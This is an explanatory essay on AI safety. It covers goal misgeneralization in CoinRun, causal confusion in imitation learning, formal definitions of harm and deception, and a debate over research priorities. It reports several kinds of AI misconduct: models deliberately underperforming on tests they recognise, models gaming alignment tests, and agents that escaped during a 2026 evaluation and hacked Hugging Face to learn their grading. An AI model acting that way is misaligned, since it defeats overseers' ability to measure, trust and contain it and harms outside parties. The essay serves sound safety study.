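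A safety argument based on what models can't do can stop being true without anyone noticing. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognised a test might do badly on purpose, and its low score would then not show what it can do. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, notes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that companies' good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to game the tests.

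A developer can still argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, as long as the argument has an expiry date. Suppose a model has a quarter of the ability that the harm requires, and that ability doubles every four months. Its successors will reach the required level in eight months, so a yearly review would come too late. The developer needs to have safeguards ready before then, and so has to build them while the models still seem too weak to need them.

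### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Testing and ability limits both concern how well a system performs, but a system may also perform skilfully under new conditions and use its skill for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard example. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was trained with a reward of 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was then moved to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it missed the coin.

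The reward was correct in the sense that it was given only for what the researchers wanted. But on every training level, an agent that sought the coin would have earned the same points as one that sought the right-hand end, so the rewards could not favour either goal, just as the pictures of stars and moons did not favour shape over location.

"Goal" may be too strong a word for what the agent had learned. An agent with only a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles would behave much the same. A habit would be less worrying than a wrong goal, because an agent that can plan might find new routes to that goal when somebody blocks the usual one.

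A loss of skill is easy to notice because the agent falls into pits or stands still. But the CoinRun agent would have looked excellent to a tester who measured only how far it got and how rarely it died. A causal model would not have solved this problem. By the theorem about robust agents, an agent that can reach the end under every relevant change must have learned what affects reaching the end, but it could still ignore the coin.

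Later researchers found remedies for the game. In the 2021 experiments, the failure became less common as researchers randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned the right goal even though the coin was always at the end in its rewarded training. It continued learning in the test levels without any information about rewards.

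These results are useful, but each remedy needs levels in which the two goals lead to different actions. Such levels are easy to build when everyone knows that the coin's position is the problem. The developers of a general-purpose model would first have to guess which other goals fit its training equally well, and then find safe situations in which pursuing those goals would make the model act differently.

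### Copying an expert for the wrong reason

Systems that learn by imitation have a related weakness. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of what the expert observed and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) pointed out that these recordings may not show which observations caused the actions.

Driving gives a simple example, known as the inertia problem. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second while a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. The driver keeps the car still in the first 299 frames and pulls away in the last one. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can predict the driver's action correctly in 99.7% of these frames by learning that a stationary car stays stationary. When this network drives, it may stop at a light and never start again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation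 Histories* (2020) addresses a closely related problem, in which a network repeats its previous action because experts usually did so.

Robots can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 20 cm to the right of the cup, and write c and b for their positions. The robot could learn to reach for

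(1 − λ)c + λ(b − 20)

for any number λ. Every value fits the demonstrations perfectly, because b − 20 always equals c. If someone then moves the bowl 10 cm, a robot with λ = 0 still finds the cup, while one with λ = 1 closes its hand 10 cm away from it. More demonstrations with the same arrangement would not change this.

The 2019 study proposed a two-step remedy, as described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). A network first learns a different way of acting for each possible set of causes, and the researchers then use targeted interventions to find out which set is right. They tested this only in fairly simple artificial settings. The 2020 copycat method needs no interventions, because it relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading clue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked while they acted, on the assumption that people look at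 what matters.

None of this is a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as "a standing hazard" of imitation learning, and nearly every version of the problem has needed its own fix. The one general remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do while the network acts, which takes a lot of the expert's time. The same paper cites recent general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It also mentions earlier researchers who blamed the network's own mistakes for leading it into unfamiliar situations, rather than causal confusion. Both explanations can be true, and the result is the same for a passenger whose car will not move.

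The problem also affects systems that learn goals from people's judgements. *Causal Machine Learning* reports experiments on three robot tasks in which a network learned goals from people's choices between pairs of attempts. Even with many comparisons to learn from, the network picked up the wrong reasons for people's choices. Companies also train language models on human preferences, but the robot experiments cannot show how often those models make the same mistake.

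### Harm, intent and deception

Engineers might hope to avoid some of these problems by telling a system directly not to harm or deceive people. To make such a rule precise, they need a causal model. In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson defined harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under some default action. In simplified form, the expected harm of an action a is

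h(a) = E[ max(0, U_default − U_a) ]

where both utilities refer to the same person in the same circumstances. Gains to one person cannot cancel losses to another, because the formula counts only the losses.

In the earlier example, a treatment leaves the recovery rate at one half. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the treatment's expected harm is 0 if it does nothing, and 0.5 if it saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have recovered. A trial would give the same results in both cases, so a system may need more than experimental results to calculate the harm.

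The definition also needs a default, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. If a doctor gives a patient the second-best drug, the patient is worse off than with the best drug but better off than with none.

Under one formal test, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. Suppose a driver will crash into the trench whatever anyone does. A thief who wants the traffic cones for scrap would still take them, but a prankster who wants to cause a crash would have no reason to, so only the prankster intends the crash. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used a similar idea in 2023 to define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. This excludes honest mistakes. To apply this definition to a language model, an evaluator would need evidence of what the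 model treats as true and of how it would behave if its statement had no effect on anyone.

The knowledge a system needs to avoid harm can also help it cause harm. A system that can calculate h(a) for each action can choose the action with the lowest value or, just as easily, the one with the highest. To avoid misleading someone, it has to predict how its words will change that person's beliefs, and it needs the same prediction to plan a lie. A system without such knowledge would be bad at sabotage, but it may hurt people by accident, as the pneumonia models could have hurt asthma patients.

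Better causal understanding would make a system more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but it would also remove some of the protection that comes from limited ability. Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on the system's goals and access. Losing that protection matters little for an X-ray classifier that only produces a score, but it may matter a great deal for an agent that runs its developer's computers.

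### Which systems deserve attention first

The case for working first on unreliable systems in everyday use is that they already injure people, and that trials, recalls and tests under new conditions can measurably reduce the harm. Others think the danger from capable general systems is much greater. In *The Problem*, published by MIRI, a group that warns of extinction from AI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress will not stop at human level, noting that programs for the board game Go improved in a year from never beating the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest. They expect superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, after which a recall would be impossible.

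Good behaviour by current models does not show that future models will be safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) prefer to identify particular dangers and build defences against each. They put cyberattacks among the most urgent, and also name biological risks and military AI. They think extra money will do more good if spent on control (limits and checks on what agents can do) than on alignment. Their main example is a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan say known control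 methods would have prevented it.

A central disagreement is whether small failures will give enough warning of large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan see the incident as evidence that they will, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm. But a warning helps only if people act on it in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

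Rapid progress in Go is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from exact results. Not every ability can be learned this way, but some dangerous ones can, since a program can check automatically whether an attack on a computer has worked. The forecasting record also makes it risky to put off safety work on capable systems on the grounds that today's models still lack some ability.

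Some of the work, such as limiting access and testing whether a system has learned the intended goal or a different one, would help with both kinds of system. The rest helps with only one kind, and the two compete for the same people and money. For example, testing a pneumonia detector at a new hospital can show that it relies on the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, but not what a much stronger model would do with its developer's passwords. Researchers studying how to control the stronger model would not find the detector's flaw.
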